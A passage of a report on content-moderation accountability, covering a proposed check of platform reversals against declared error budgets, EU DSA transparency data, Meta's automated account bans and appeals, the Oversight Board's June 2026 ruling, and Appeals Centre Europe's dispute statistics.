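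The minimum is valid no matter who appeals, although selection among appellants makes the reversal rate unusable as an estimate. If only confident, well-educated users appeal, the platform will reverse fewer of its mistakes, and the minimum will be further below the true number.

In the paper's example, a platform makes 1,000,000 removals, reverses 47,000 of them and has an error budget of 3%, which allows 30,000 mistakes. For the platform to have stayed within its budget, at least 17,000 of the reversals (36.2%) would have to be of removals that were not mistakes. In general, the finding that the platform exceeded its budget holds as long as the share of such reversals, *ε*, is below 1 − *bD*/*R*, where *b* is the budget, *D* is the number of removals and *R* is the number of reversals. The platform can publish this break-even value so that readers can judge whether its reviewers could be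 wrong that often.

The platform also doesn't have to wait for every appeal to arrive. The count of reversals can only grow, so once it exceeds what the promise allows, later appeals cannot change the finding. With no false concessions, the platform in the example would pass 30,000 reversals after about 64% of its eventual total. A platform heading for 150,000 reversals would pass 30,000 after 20% of its total.

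Comparing reversals with a limit promised in advance works better than comparing them with an audit sample, because a promised limit of 3% stays at 3% when the error rate rises. Agarwal and colleagues first built the audit version and concluded that it does not work. In that version, staff re-examine randomly chosen removals, estimate what share of all removals were wrong and add a safety margin to set a maximum. Reversals above that maximum trigger an alarm. If moderation deteriorates until 10% of removals are wrong, a sound audit will put the maximum slightly above 10%. Reversals of wrongful removals can never exceed 10%, so they cannot trigger the alarm, however bad moderation becomes. If the alarm does go off, the likely fault is in the audit or the records.

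The method works only if reviewers use the same evidence and the same version of the policy as the original decision, and are neither more nor less willing to find a breach. This excludes the car seat with its late certificate, goodwill restorations and any platform that restores posts whenever it is in doubt. The count of reversals must also include only reversals of the removals being examined, however late they arrive. If a company's table of restored posts includes older removals, or posts that engineers restored in bulk after withdrawing a faulty classifier, *R* will be too large. Agarwal and colleagues think such a mismatch is the most likely explanation when the check finds a broken promise, and would investigate it first.

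The check can show that a platform missed its target, but not that the platform met it. For example, if users can appeal against only 20,000 of a million removals, *R* can never reach 30,000, which is 3% of the total. The check therefore couldn't detect a breach of a 3% budget even if every removal were wrong. Agarwal and colleagues want such cases reported as uninformative. They also rule out using the method as evidence that moderation doesn't discriminate, because the counts don't compare groups of people.

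The paper is purely theoretical. It does not test the check on records from Meta or anyone else, so it does not show how often the number of real reversals exceeds a reasonable budget. According to the paper, applying the check to one past group of removals would test the main practical assumptions. Meta presumably has the records to do that.

### Why EU reports do not yet allow the check

The DSA requires platforms to publish how accurate their automated moderation was, but it does not require them to commit to a level of accuracy in advance. TikTok reported 97.6% accuracy, and it would not have broken any commitment under the DSA if the figure had been 90%.

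The law also does not define how platforms should calculate accuracy. A platform may count every decision as correct unless it was overturned after a complaint. Its reported accuracy would then rise if it rejected more complaints, and the number of reversals could not serve as an independent check because the accuracy figure is calculated from it. Re-examining a random sample of decisions avoids this problem but takes more work. The new templates do at least require platforms to explain their method.

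Even if there were a promise to test against the published counts, those counts would not agree with each other. According to the tabulation, TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions in the second half of 2025. That equals 6.4% of the 112 million removals that Social Media Today reported, 4.2% of the 169 million actions on TikTok's own initiative in the public database, and 2.8% of the 259 million in its transparency report. All three rates exceed the 2.4% of automated removals that TikTok considers wrong, which seems to be the kind of contradiction that Agarwal and colleagues are looking for.

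It isn't evidence against TikTok, though. The 2.4% covers only automated decisions, whereas users can also complain about decisions that people made. Some successful complaints may have come from users who reported a video that TikTok then wrongly left up. These mistakes are missed violations, so they don't belong in *R*. Some successful complaints will have been about decisions from the previous half-year, because users have six months to complain. And the total doesn't show how many reversals rested on new evidence.

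Successful complaints from people who report content could provide a separate check on the share of violations a platform catches. If a platform correctly removes at most a million posts and later concedes that it missed another 140,000, it caught at most 88% of the violations, so it cannot have met a target of 95%. The calculation must include all of the platform's correct removals, including any made by other teams or systems, or the calculated maximum will be too low.

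Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms declare an error budget in advance for each defined group of removals and publish it alongside the reversals from that group. They expect that companies would choose generous budgets to be safe, so they would require the published budget to be the one staff actually work towards. A regulator could check this only with access to internal documents. They accept that separate budgets for every policy, market and language would be a heavy burden, and would require them only where there are enough removals to make the check useful.

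### Junk appeals and automatic granting

All these measures assume that appeals come from people and that the platform considers them seriously. Take again the invented platform that makes a million removals, 10,000 of them wrong. It receives 2,000 good appeals and 9,900 bad ones, and decides 95% of each kind correctly. Now suppose that bots appeal against another 300,000 removals, all of them correct, or that the platform has software grant every appeal to save work:

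| | Appeals | Reversals (*R*) | Reversal rate | Wrongful removals corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original situation | 11,900 | 2,395 | 20% | 1,900 |
| Bots add 300,000 bad appeals | 311,900 | 17,395 | 5.6% | 1,900 |
| Software grants every original appeal | 11,900 | 11,900 | 100% | 2,000 |
| Software grants every appeal, bots' included | 311,900 | 311,900 | 100% | 2,000 |

Moderation is equally accurate in all four rows. But the surge in junk appeals cuts the reversal rate by almost three quarters, so a regulator who treated that rate as an error rate would think moderation had improved. A regulator who tracked the number of reversals would see it rise sevenfold and suspect that moderation had worsened. If the platform let software grant some appeals while bots were sending junk, the two effects could cancel out and leave the published rate almost unchanged.

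The lower bound holds in every row as long as the calculation uses the right value of *ε*. The share of reversals that were not true concessions rises from 21% in the original situation to 89% after the flood. Removing these reversals leaves 1,900 true concessions in both cases, well below the 10,000 removals that were actually wrong.

An auditor who doesn't notice the change in *ε* could overestimate the number of wrong removals. Suppose she measured *ε* at 21% before the bots arrived, and allows for 25% to be safe. After they arrive, she calculates that at least 13,046 removals, or 1.3%, were wrong. If the platform had promised at most 1.2%, she would accuse it of breaking its promise, even though its real error rate is 1%.

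This also makes the 36.2% in the paper's example a narrower margin than it looks. Agarwal and colleagues present it as wide because a platform would have to be wrong about more than a third of the appeals it granted. But a reviewer who is right 95% of the time will be wrong about that share of granted appeals once bad appeals outnumber good ones by about eleven to one. That ratio is plausible on a platform where anyone can generate appeals with a language model.

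Counting each removal only once limits the damage somewhat. A thousand appeals against the same removal can add at most one to *R*, although they may add a thousand to the published number of complaints. Junk appeals can also lower *R* if overwhelmed reviewers start rejecting appeals in bulk. The check then stops flagging a problem, and more of the 2,000 people with good appeals lose.

Automatic granting doesn't always distort the figures. When software restores a post because engineers have found that its hash was in the matching bank by mistake, the platform has conceded an error. Software may also grant an appeal because the post seems harmless enough and a review would cost more than a mistake. That may be a sensible way to treat users, but the platform has not decided whether the removal was wrong, so the reversal cannot count towards the minimum without further review.

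Agarwal and colleagues suggest measuring *ε* by having staff re-examine a random sample of granted appeals under the original standard, without knowing that the appeals had succeeded. In the flooded example, a sample of 400 would contain about 356 reversals that should not have happened. The sample has to come from the same period and the same group of removals as the count, because a company-wide average could hide a flood that affects only one language or policy.

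## Account bans at Meta

Losing an account is far worse for a user than losing a post, because years of photographs and messages go with it, and a small business may lose its customers. Many people whose Facebook or Instagram accounts Meta disabled in 2025 and 2026 said that the company refused their appeals almost at once and never explained what they had done. In its first ruling on a disabled account, in June 2026, the Oversight Board upheld the ban but criticised how Meta bans people and hears their appeals.

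### Two routes to a ban

For most violations, Meta warns people several times before it bans them. When it removes a post it may add a strike to the account. Meta's *Restricting accounts* gives the scale of penalties for Facebook:

| Strikes | Usual penalty on Facebook |
|---|---|
| 1 | Warning |
| 2 to 6 | Temporary loss of some features, such as posting in groups |
| 7 | 1 day without posting or commenting |
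| 8 | 3 days |
| 9 | 7 days |
| 10 or more | 30 days |

Strikes expire after a year. If the violations continue, Meta disables the account. Meta told the Oversight Board that it uses one threshold for ordinary strikes and another for severe ones, but the Board's June ruling, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), gives neither number. Meta's public pages also contradict each other. According to Meta's *Disabling accounts*, a user may face a 30-day restriction or lose the account after five strikes, but on the scale above, the 30-day restriction starts at ten.

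Software can add strikes faster than a user can contest them. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) warned that violations identified by automated systems can accumulate until Meta disables an account. Meta removes a strike if the user wins an appeal, but the user may already have lost the account by then.

Instagram users get strikes too, but Meta doesn't suspend their accounts for days or weeks as it does on Facebook. Meta told the Board that it only stops them from broadcasting live. Live broadcasting requires more than 1,000 followers, so a user with 300 could go from warnings to a permanent ban without first facing a restriction that affected her.

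Meta can also disable an account without first issuing warnings, after a single violation that it considers egregious. The Board calls this "one and done". Child sexual exploitation is Meta's usual example, but serious threats of violence, high-risk drugs and human exploitation can also lead to an immediate ban. Meta may ban a user who has posted nothing, because she liked or saved forbidden material or belonged to a group that it removed for child exploitation. Under its *Account Integrity* policy, Meta may also disable other accounts with the same owner, so a person can lose all her accounts because of one mistaken finding.

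Meta has described the division of work between software and people only in general terms. Its policy refers to "a combination of automated and manual systems". In March, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI would take over much of its enforcement, but promised that people would "continue to play a key role" in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against bans. That could mean that a person decides every such appeal, or that people supervise a model that decides them. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* is more definite and gives people the final decision.

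Meta is also reducing the number of people available for this work. According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), the company planned to rely less on outside contractors and was testing tools built on large language models. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta later laid off thousands of staff, including people who had judged accounts and appeals.

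### The disputed bans of 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2025, users in several countries reported that Meta was disabling accounts in waves. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) collects much of the press coverage. ABC News in Australia reported on Madison Archer, a beautician who had spent nine years building her business account on Instagram. After she posted a video of herself with her daughter, Meta banned her for child sexual exploitation and refused her appeal. When ABC News contacted Meta, the company restored the account and apologised: "We're sorry that we've got this wrong".

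The same accusation appears in *Locked out of Instagram or Facebook*, by the Baltimore station WMAR-2 News. The station interviewed Amy Kline, a private tutor, and Mackenzie Blake, a college student who sometimes works at a preschool. Both asked what they had done. Blake said Meta refused to tell her, citing privacy and security, although the account was her own. Both women got their accounts back after the station contacted Meta.

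Constantin also relays cases from the New York Times. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta accused her of fraud and deception. It rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, and Meta then banned the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but Meta restored the accounts only after the Times intervened.

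In September 2026 Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and her Instagram accounts. The Canadian Press and CBC News spoke to her, and SmarterArticles recounts their reports. Meta told her only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". Within minutes of appealing, she learned that her case was closed and that she could not appeal again. She then paid US$14.99 for a Meta Verified subscription, expecting it to get her a human agent. She got another chatbot, which closed her ticket because she had reached her limit of support interactions. Ault suspects that someone tried to hack her because she found a record of suspicious login attempts. Meta has not publicly explained the ban.

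### What Meta has admitted and what users infer

Meta has admitted that software wrongly disabled at least one prominent account. In October 2026, it took down the Instagram account of the No Kings movement on a weekend when the movement's protests against President Trump were taking place nationwide. A Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, apologised and blamed "automated systems" that act on accounts that post, share or comment very frequently, according to The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026). The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026) quotes a more specific explanation from Stone, who attributed the error mainly to a spike in the account's "reading" behaviour. On either explanation, the system reacted to the account's level of activity rather than to what it posted. The Oversight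 Board said that Meta should have covered No Kings under cross-check, its programme of extra review for prominent accounts, which would probably have prevented the mistake.

Another Meta spokesman, Daniel Roberts, said that older moderation software had banned all five accounts The New York Times had asked about. He said this to defend the company's newer AI from blame for the bans.

In the other cases, it is less clear who or what made the decision. Meta admitted its mistake about Archer but did not say whether software or a person had made it. It restored the accounts of Kline and Blake without answering the station's questions. Stone acknowledged a "technical error" in June 2025, but he said it affected some Facebook groups.

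The claim that software also rejected the appeals rests mostly on how fast the refusals came. Speed alone doesn't prove it, because hurried moderators also decide within seconds. But Ault lost within minutes, so a moderator would also have had to pick up her case almost as soon as she filed it, which is hard to imagine if there was any queue. Hanson's week-long wait doesn't settle the question, since software can also leave a case waiting.

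Ault's experience is hard to reconcile with Meta's statement that people make the final decision on appeals against bans. Either a person refused her within minutes, or Meta didn't count her request as that kind of appeal, or software made the decision despite the statement. Meta could easily clear this up, but it did not respond to CBC News and referred The Canadian Press to a blog post about its support tools.

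These stories also can't show how often Meta bans people wrongly. Reporters mostly hear from users who feel wronged, and some of those users will be mistaken or lying. WMAR-2 News counted 65,000 signatures on a petition about disabled accounts, which shows that many people care but doesn't give an error rate. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Michael McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, says Meta disables billions of accounts every year. The two services don't have that many human users, so most of the disabled accounts must be fake or throwaway. Still, if Meta disabled 2 billion accounts in a year and only one in 10,000 belonged to a real person who had done nothing wrong, 200,000 people would be in Ault's position.

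Roberts said the newer tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. If staff made 100 mistakes on a set of cases, the tools would make 87. That would be an improvement in first decisions, assuming Meta measured it fairly, but the figures are little help in judging whether a particular appeal is justified.

### The AI support assistant

The chatbots that banned users complain about may have no power to decide their appeals. Meta launched its AI support assistant in March 2026 and says it typically responds in under five seconds. According to Meta's *Customer support*, the assistant can explain why Meta removed a post, set out the options for appeal and track an appeal's progress. On Facebook it can also reset a password or change privacy settings. Deciding appeals is not among its listed functions.

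Users who can log in can use the assistant wherever Meta AI is available. For those who can't, Meta has started with "select cases" in the United States and Canada. Banned users usually can't log in, so the people with the most serious problem have had the least access to it.

Giving the assistant more power would create other risks. Constantin reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts. An assistant that can return an account to its owner can also give it to a thief who tells a convincing story. This risk justifies an extra step, such as an identity check, before Meta restores an account, but it doesn't justify withholding the reason for a ban from the banned user.

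The Oversight Board thinks that AI assistants could help users understand the rules, as long as their answers match the policies. Meta would first have to correct the policies, because its public pages disagree on whether the 30-day restriction starts at five strikes or at ten. An assistant that relied on those pages could give either answer and cite Meta as the source.

### The Oversight Board's June 2026 decision

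The Board's first such case, which Meta itself referred, involved an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had little in common with Archer's or Ault's. Two posts showed a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. A third made a sexual accusation against her. The other two used an anti-gay slur against politicians and showed a couple who appeared to be having oral sex on public transport. Meta had already barred the account from live broadcasting ten times, seven of them for 30 days. The account was close to the strike threshold for a ban but had not crossed it, and Meta disabled it by the egregious route because of the two threats.

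The Board agreed with the ban. It judged the threats credible and found that no milder penalty would have kept the journalist safe. It also found that Meta had failed her by not reviewing either threat promptly, which left her at risk for a prolonged period. She had to complain to Meta employees she knew. After they first escalated her complaint, Meta removed the sexual accusation and added a strike, but it did not act on the bullseyes. It identified the threats only after a second escalation.

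As with the banned users who got their accounts back when a reporter called, the ordinary channel failed her, and Meta changed its decision once someone with better access asked again. SMEX, a digital-rights group working in Lebanon and the surrounding region, believes this dependence on personal contacts breaches the principle of non-discrimination.

The Board argued that the delay was also unfair to the account holder, since earlier action might have given him more chances to correct his behaviour. That seems generous, because he had already ignored ten restrictions. The argument is more convincing as a criticism of Instagram's penalties, because blocking live broadcasts does little to stop someone who makes threats in ordinary posts. The Board suggested blocking new posts for a set period instead.

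The Oversight Board took public comments for two weeks and received more than 750 that met its terms (*Public Comments Portal*, 2026). Most came from users writing about their own bans. Many said that Meta had accused them of child exploitation over posts that had nothing to do with it. Others said that strangers had taken over their accounts before the bans, that they could find no way to appeal, or that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board described these reports as anecdotal, but noted that many seemed to involve one-and-done bans.

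It then set out principles for Meta and other platforms. Platforms should tell banned users which rule they broke, and let them read the reasons and file an appeal even after they lose the account. Platforms should also disclose what part automation played in the review and the penalty, and whether a government asked for either. Appellants should be able to give their grounds in writing, perhaps with ready-made tags such as "it's satire" for exceptions that the rules allow. Platforms should prioritise human review in edge cases, especially for bans imposed after a single violation. They should also publish how many accounts they disable by each route and under which rule, which would at least show how many people Meta accuses of child exploitation.

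The Board asks for less human review than the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which wants a person to decide every appeal. The Board accepts that AI can make reviews more accurate and thorough, but it objects to appeals that "run the same decision through the same automated process" in the expectation of a different result.

These principles are not formal recommendations. The Board made none because the case was a pilot, but it expects to issue some in future account cases. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* reported this correctly, but other outlets and Meta referred to recommendations. In the statement quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, Meta welcomed the decision, noted that the Board had upheld the ban, and promised initial responses after a review. WMAR-2 News reported that Meta had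 60 days to respond publicly and had not yet done so. Meta did not have to reverse the ban, and the principles did not require it to change its appeals process.

At the time of the June decision, banned users could not take their own cases to the Board. *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (Oversight Board, 2026) announced another account case in December 2026, also referred by Meta. The Instagram account had a racial slur in its name and Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders in its profile picture. A human reviewer had found that the picture broke Meta's rules, and the user never appealed. Most of the 750 comments were about Meta banning the wrong people, but neither this case nor the June one involves a user who makes that claim.

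### Why a second look can repeat the first mistake

A numerical example illustrates the Board's criticism of repeated automated review. Suppose software bans 100,000 accounts, 1,000 of them wrongly, and everyone appeals. In one version, the same model reviews the same material again and reaches the same result every time. In the other, reviewers whose errors are independent of the model's decide the appeals and are wrong 5% of the time.

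| Who decides the appeals | Wrongly banned users restored | Rightly banned users restored | Appeals decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model again | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 99,000 | 99% |
| Independent reviewers | 950 of 1,000 | 4,950 of 99,000 | 95% |

A company that chose between the two appeal systems by overall accuracy would pick the first, even though it never helps anybody.

The company would also have a legitimate reason for its choice, because if the bans were for child exploitation, the independent reviewers would have let 4,950 offenders back in. But it could have a second independent reviewer check the 5,900 accounts that the first wanted to restore. About 900 of the wrongly banned users would still get their accounts back, along with roughly 250 offenders. Real reviewers' mistakes would overlap more than these figures assume, since they share a rulebook. A second review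 helps more when it differs more from the first, so a newer model might also catch some of the older one's errors.

An appeal can differ from the first review by considering new evidence. The people who hacked Athenia Rodney's account may really have put forbidden material on it. If so, a model or a person reviewing the material again would be right to classify it as forbidden. The evidence in her favour would be the login history and her own explanation, and an appeal that considers neither will uphold the ban however good the reviewer is.

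After a recommendation by the Oversight Board, Meta gave users who appealed against hate-speech removals a way to say what they had meant. Meta received more than seven million of these appeals in February 2024, and the Board reports that eight in ten of the appellants used the option. One in three of those users said that the post was a joke, and one in five said that it was meant to raise awareness. The figures don't show whether these answers changed any outcomes, and anyone can claim to have been joking. A text box like the one Meta has promised EU users would allow more specific explanations, which a reviewer could check.

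Human reviewers can also repeat mistakes, particularly when they judge appeals against their own decisions. SMEX cites an October 2025 decision in which the Board recommended that Meta stop allowing this.

The Board would send edge cases to people first, but it doesn't define "edge case". Selecting the cases in which a model is least certain, a natural choice for a platform, would have missed the Al-Shifa video, which Meta's classifiers classified with high confidence. To catch such mistakes, a platform has to select cases by something other than the model's score. Meta has already done this with some posts. After its software removed a Brazilian breast-cancer awareness image as nudity, the company improved the software's ability to recognise breast-cancer context. In one 30-day period in 2023, this contributed to sending human reviewers 2,500 posts that Meta would previously have removed.

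Meta says that its newer AI stopped the takeover of one account after detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Meta should be able to use the same signs to send a ban appeal to a person who can see the login history. If Ault is right about the suspicious logins, her appeal would have been one of those sent.

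## Appeals Centre Europe and review outside the platform

Article 21 of the DSA lets users in the EU take a moderation dispute to an out-of-court dispute settlement body, an organisation that a national regulator has certified to review platforms' decisions. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. It ruled against the platform in almost nine out of ten of the cases it decided. In most of them, though, its staff had never seen the disputed post or account, because the platform had not supplied it.

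### Certification and its limits

Only organisations based in the EU can become dispute settlement bodies. According to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, they must be independent of platforms and users, have relevant expertise and publish fair rules of procedure. They may not base their decision-makers' pay on who wins. Certification lasts up to five years and is valid throughout the EU, but the regulator that granted it can revoke it.

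The Commission lists nine bodies, and their scope varies widely. One Hungarian body accepts all types of dispute but works only in Hungarian, while the German body User Rights covers a handful of named platforms.

The user chooses the dispute settlement body. She doesn't have to complain to the platform first, although the Centre recommends it because the platform may reverse its decision. Bodies normally have 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in complex cases, according to *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, a summary by the Czech telecoms regulator, CTU. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but doesn't have to carry out its decision. Either side can still go to court.

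### Who pays, and what that encourages

Users pay nothing or a nominal fee. The platform pays the body a fee that may not exceed the cost of the procedure, and if the user wins, it also reimburses her fee and reasonable expenses. A user who loses doesn't have to cover the platform's costs unless she manifestly acted in bad faith.

For example, *Service Fees*, the price list of the Italian body ADR Center, sets the platform's fee at €500 for a standard decision, which takes up to two hours of work, and at up to €1,500 for a complex one. The platform owes these fees even if it ignores the dispute. It pays €250 if it gives in before the decision, and nothing if the case is inadmissible.

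Filing is therefore worth a few minutes even for a user with only a slim chance of winning. This helps people who could never afford a lawyer, but it also means that price does not discourage hopeless disputes.

A platform can save money by making fewer mistakes, but it can also save €250 on a standard ADR Center case by restoring the post early, even if the removal was right.

Platforms save money when users don't file disputes, but the law relies on platforms to tell users about the dispute settlement bodies. In ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), the certified bodies complain that platforms often hide this information. One notice offered only a link labelled "Information for people in the EU", which users had to open to learn that they might be able to use a dispute settlement body. TikTok told the network in August 2025 that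 it expected to improve its information by the end of the year, but it didn't answer when the network asked about progress in December. This may have been neglect rather than an attempt to save money, but TikTok had no financial reason to hurry.

Dispute settlement bodies need cases to cover their costs. For example, a body that spends €400,000 a year on salaries and rent and charges €500 per decision would need 800 paid decisions a year to break even. It can't charge more than a case costs, which limits its profit, but it still needs volume. It would earn €500 by accepting a dispute of borderline eligibility and nothing by rejecting it. Because users choose where to go, a body also has some reason to want a reputation for siding with them.

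Several things work against this. Regulators can revoke certification, and platforms have a good excuse to ignore the decisions of a body that rules carelessly. The Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán's *Information Note re the decision to certify the Appeals Centre Europe* (2025) states that pay at the Centre depends on neither the number nor the outcome of disputes. The regulator also monitors the Centre's fees. These safeguards protect individual decisions better than they protect the choice of which cases to accept, because the Centre still needs the income from disputes even if no reviewer earns a bonus.

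The Oversight Board Trust, which Meta set up but no longer controls, gave the Centre its start-up grant. The Centre's three founding directors were also trustees of the trust. Coimisiún na Meán nevertheless found the Centre independent of Meta, partly because the grant was irrevocable and could not be renewed. The Centre now relies on fees it charges social media companies for each case, according to RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body*.

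### One dispute from start to finish

Suppose Facebook removed the Lyon nurse's hospital video and Meta rejected her internal complaint. She can then create an account on Appeals Centre Europe's website and fill in a short form in French. When the Centre opened, its *Rules of Procedure* set a €5 fee, which the Centre refunded to users who won. Filing is now free.

The Centre first checks whether it can take the case. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. For removals and suspensions, the platform must have acted within the last six months. The Centre judges cases by the platform's own rules and does not decide whether a post is illegal.

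The Appeals Centre also turns away disputes about impersonation, hacked accounts, copyright and child sexual abuse material. A European whom Meta wrongly banned for child sexual exploitation, as it did the beautician Madison Archer, would therefore probably have to take the dispute to another body.

The nurse's case is eligible, so the Centre asks Meta for the video. Meta has 30 days to send it. If it does, a case reviewer watches the video and decides whether the removal was consistent with Meta's rules, including exceptions and standards that refer to human rights. The reviewer can pass a difficult case to a specialist. Even if the video didn't break the rule Meta cited, the Centre may uphold the removal under its rules of procedure because the video broke a different one.

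If Meta sends nothing, the Centre may issue a default decision in her favour. This ruling is procedural and doesn't mean that anyone found the video acceptable. Without default decisions, a platform could win every dispute by not responding. Unlike a court, however, the Centre can't enforce a default decision. It can only send the decision to Meta, which may not follow it.

Someone who wants a post taken down has an advantage over someone appealing a removal or suspension. The post is still online, so a reviewer can open the link and decide the case even if the platform doesn't supply the content. The reviewer can't do this with a removed video or a suspended account.

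The Centre took an average of 65 days to decide a case. That is quick compared with a lawsuit, but by then few people will be looking for news of the attack the nurse filmed.

### The figures for April 2025 to March 2026

Appeals Centre Europe received about 12,400 eligible disputes, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The monthly number rose ninefold, from 177 in April 2025 to 1,595 in March 2026, partly because the Centre began accepting disputes about Instagram in May and about account suspensions in June. User groups also filed many disputes in March.

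By the end of the period the Centre had made 10,285 decisions:

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |
| Reviewed, platform's decision overturned | 1,714 | 17% |
| Reviewed, platform's decision upheld | 1,193 | 12% |

Where reviewers saw the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Their chance of seeing it depended heavily on what the user wanted:

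| Dispute | Eligible | Decided after review | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | over 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removed content | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left up | nearly 5,000 | over 2,100 | 63% |

Suspended users had the most to lose but were by far the least likely to get a review. When they did get one, the Centre usually sided with the platform. In one case, it agreed with TikTok's ban of a user in the Netherlands whose content praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment. Because the Centre reviewed so few cases, and platforms determined which ones it could examine, we can't use the 35% to estimate how many of the other bans were mistaken.

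### Why platforms don't send the content

Platforms sometimes say they can't find the content, even when the user has supplied all the details the platforms had agreed were necessary. In other cases they send only the short biography from the user's profile. Thomas Hughes, the Centre's chief executive, says platforms often blame "operational limitations", according to Courthouse News' *Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system*.

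Platforms also argue that many cases fall outside Article 21. The article covers decisions about information that users provide, and platforms say that they ban many accounts for behaviour instead. The ODS Network accepts this for bans over, say, logging in from a blocked device or stealing passwords. It objects when a platform also describes a ban for repeated strikes as behavioural, because each strike rests on a particular post. That seems right, since the ban still depends on decisions about content.

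The distinction still leaves a gap. Meta attributed the No Kings error mainly to a spike in "reading" behaviour. If it mistakenly banned a European account over such a spike, the case would probably fall outside Article 21, even under the network's own interpretation.

Some platforms refuse to take part in outside review because the restriction has already ended. In an example from the network, a user posted about a candidate shortly before an election on 1 December. The platform removed the post on 26 November, restored it on 3 December and then declined to engage, arguing that there was no longer a dispute. If regulators accepted this argument, a platform could avoid outside review by keeping its restrictions short.

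Privacy concerns arise mainly over how much context platforms share with reviewers. A reviewer may not understand a comment without the video it responds to and the surrounding thread, which can contain other people's personal data. According to the network, which the Centre helped to found, platforms hesitate to share such material because they aren't sure that the GDPR gives them a legal basis. The network argues that the duty to engage in good faith requires them to share it, and that the GDPR permits this because companies may process personal data to meet a legal obligation or pursue a legitimate interest. It has asked regulators to confirm this reading. The argument is strongest for a post whose own author requested the review, but a platform has better reason to ask how much the reviewer needs when the material is a long thread of strangers' comments.

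YouTube was the least cooperative platform in the Centre's first report. By August 2025 it had sent the Centre no content, and the Centre had decided only 29 of 343 eligible disputes, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025). YouTube disputed the findings because the Centre had not reviewed all the flagged content, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*, though the Centre had little way to review removed videos that YouTube hadn't sent.

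The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has supplied its first content. The network regards such agreements as useful but says platforms may not make them a condition of cooperating. YouTube also maintains that comments fall outside the DSA. The agreement has so far done little for people whose videos YouTube removed. The Centre's breakdown of reviewed removals contains 591 decisions about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and none about YouTube.

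### Why 85.5% is not an error rate

In the second half of 2025, users submitted 14,989 disputes against the largest platforms to the Centre and the other dispute bodies, or about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that those platforms decided. The bodies decided 7,770 disputes, and 6,641 of them (85.5%) went against the platform, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. The paper suggests that stronger cases may reach these bodies, or that platforms may be too generous to themselves when they review their own decisions.

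Default decisions are a simpler explanation, and probably the most important one. The tabulation doesn't separate them from reviewed cases. If *d* is the share of decisions made by default and *r* is the share of reviewed cases that go against the platform, then the overall share against the platform is

*d* + (1 − *d*)*r*.

For the Centre's year, *d* is 72% and *r* is 59%, so 88% of decisions would go against platforms. A body that issued default decisions in 72% of its cases and decided the rest by coin toss would still rule against platforms 86% of the time. If reviewers at all the bodies agreed with users as often as the Centre's did, a default share of about 65% would produce the 85.5%.

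Even the 59% comes from an unusual set of cases. Three civil-society groups, including the Slovak organisation digiQ, brought more than 1,000 of the disputes that the Centre reviewed. They selected posts they believed were hate speech, and the Centre agreed with them in 68% of cases. Excluding about 1,000 disputes at that rate would lower the Centre's overall figure to about 54%.

The overturn rate also varies by subject. The Centre overturned 70% of decisions to leave up alleged hate speech but only 31% of decisions to leave up alleged misinformation. A campaign group that switched its appeals from one subject to the other could change the overall rate even if no platform changed its moderation.

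Platforms also influence the result, because they determine which removed posts and suspended accounts reviewers can examine. If they withhold the cases they expect to lose, 59% is too low. If they concede obvious mistakes before a decision, those cases may never be counted, which would also make the figure too low. Some overturned decisions will be honest disagreements about a vague rule.

Each reviewed case is still useful on its own, because the reviewer has compared the post with the platform's rule and given reasons. The platform can use those reasons to look for the same mistake elsewhere, but it can learn almost nothing about its moderation from a default decision.

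### What platforms do with the decisions

Nobody has published a reliable overall figure for how often platforms implement the Centre's decisions. The Centre doesn't consistently learn whether a decision was implemented, although platforms must publicly report the share they don't implement. The ODS Network describes implementation rates as low.

The clearest evidence comes from the disputes brought by the three civil-society groups. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on these disputes and knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. For the rest, the platforms either rejected the decision or didn't reply. RTÉ's report applies the phrase "handful of cases" to harmful content in general, but Appeals Centre Europe uses it only for these groups' disputes.

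Some individual complaints have succeeded, which shows that the procedure can work but not how often it does. TikTok told the Centre that it had implemented a decision in favour of a Romanian user whose account it had suspended for hate speech. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 after Meta removed an artistic nude, although the nipples were blurred as its rules required. Meta restored the image the following March.

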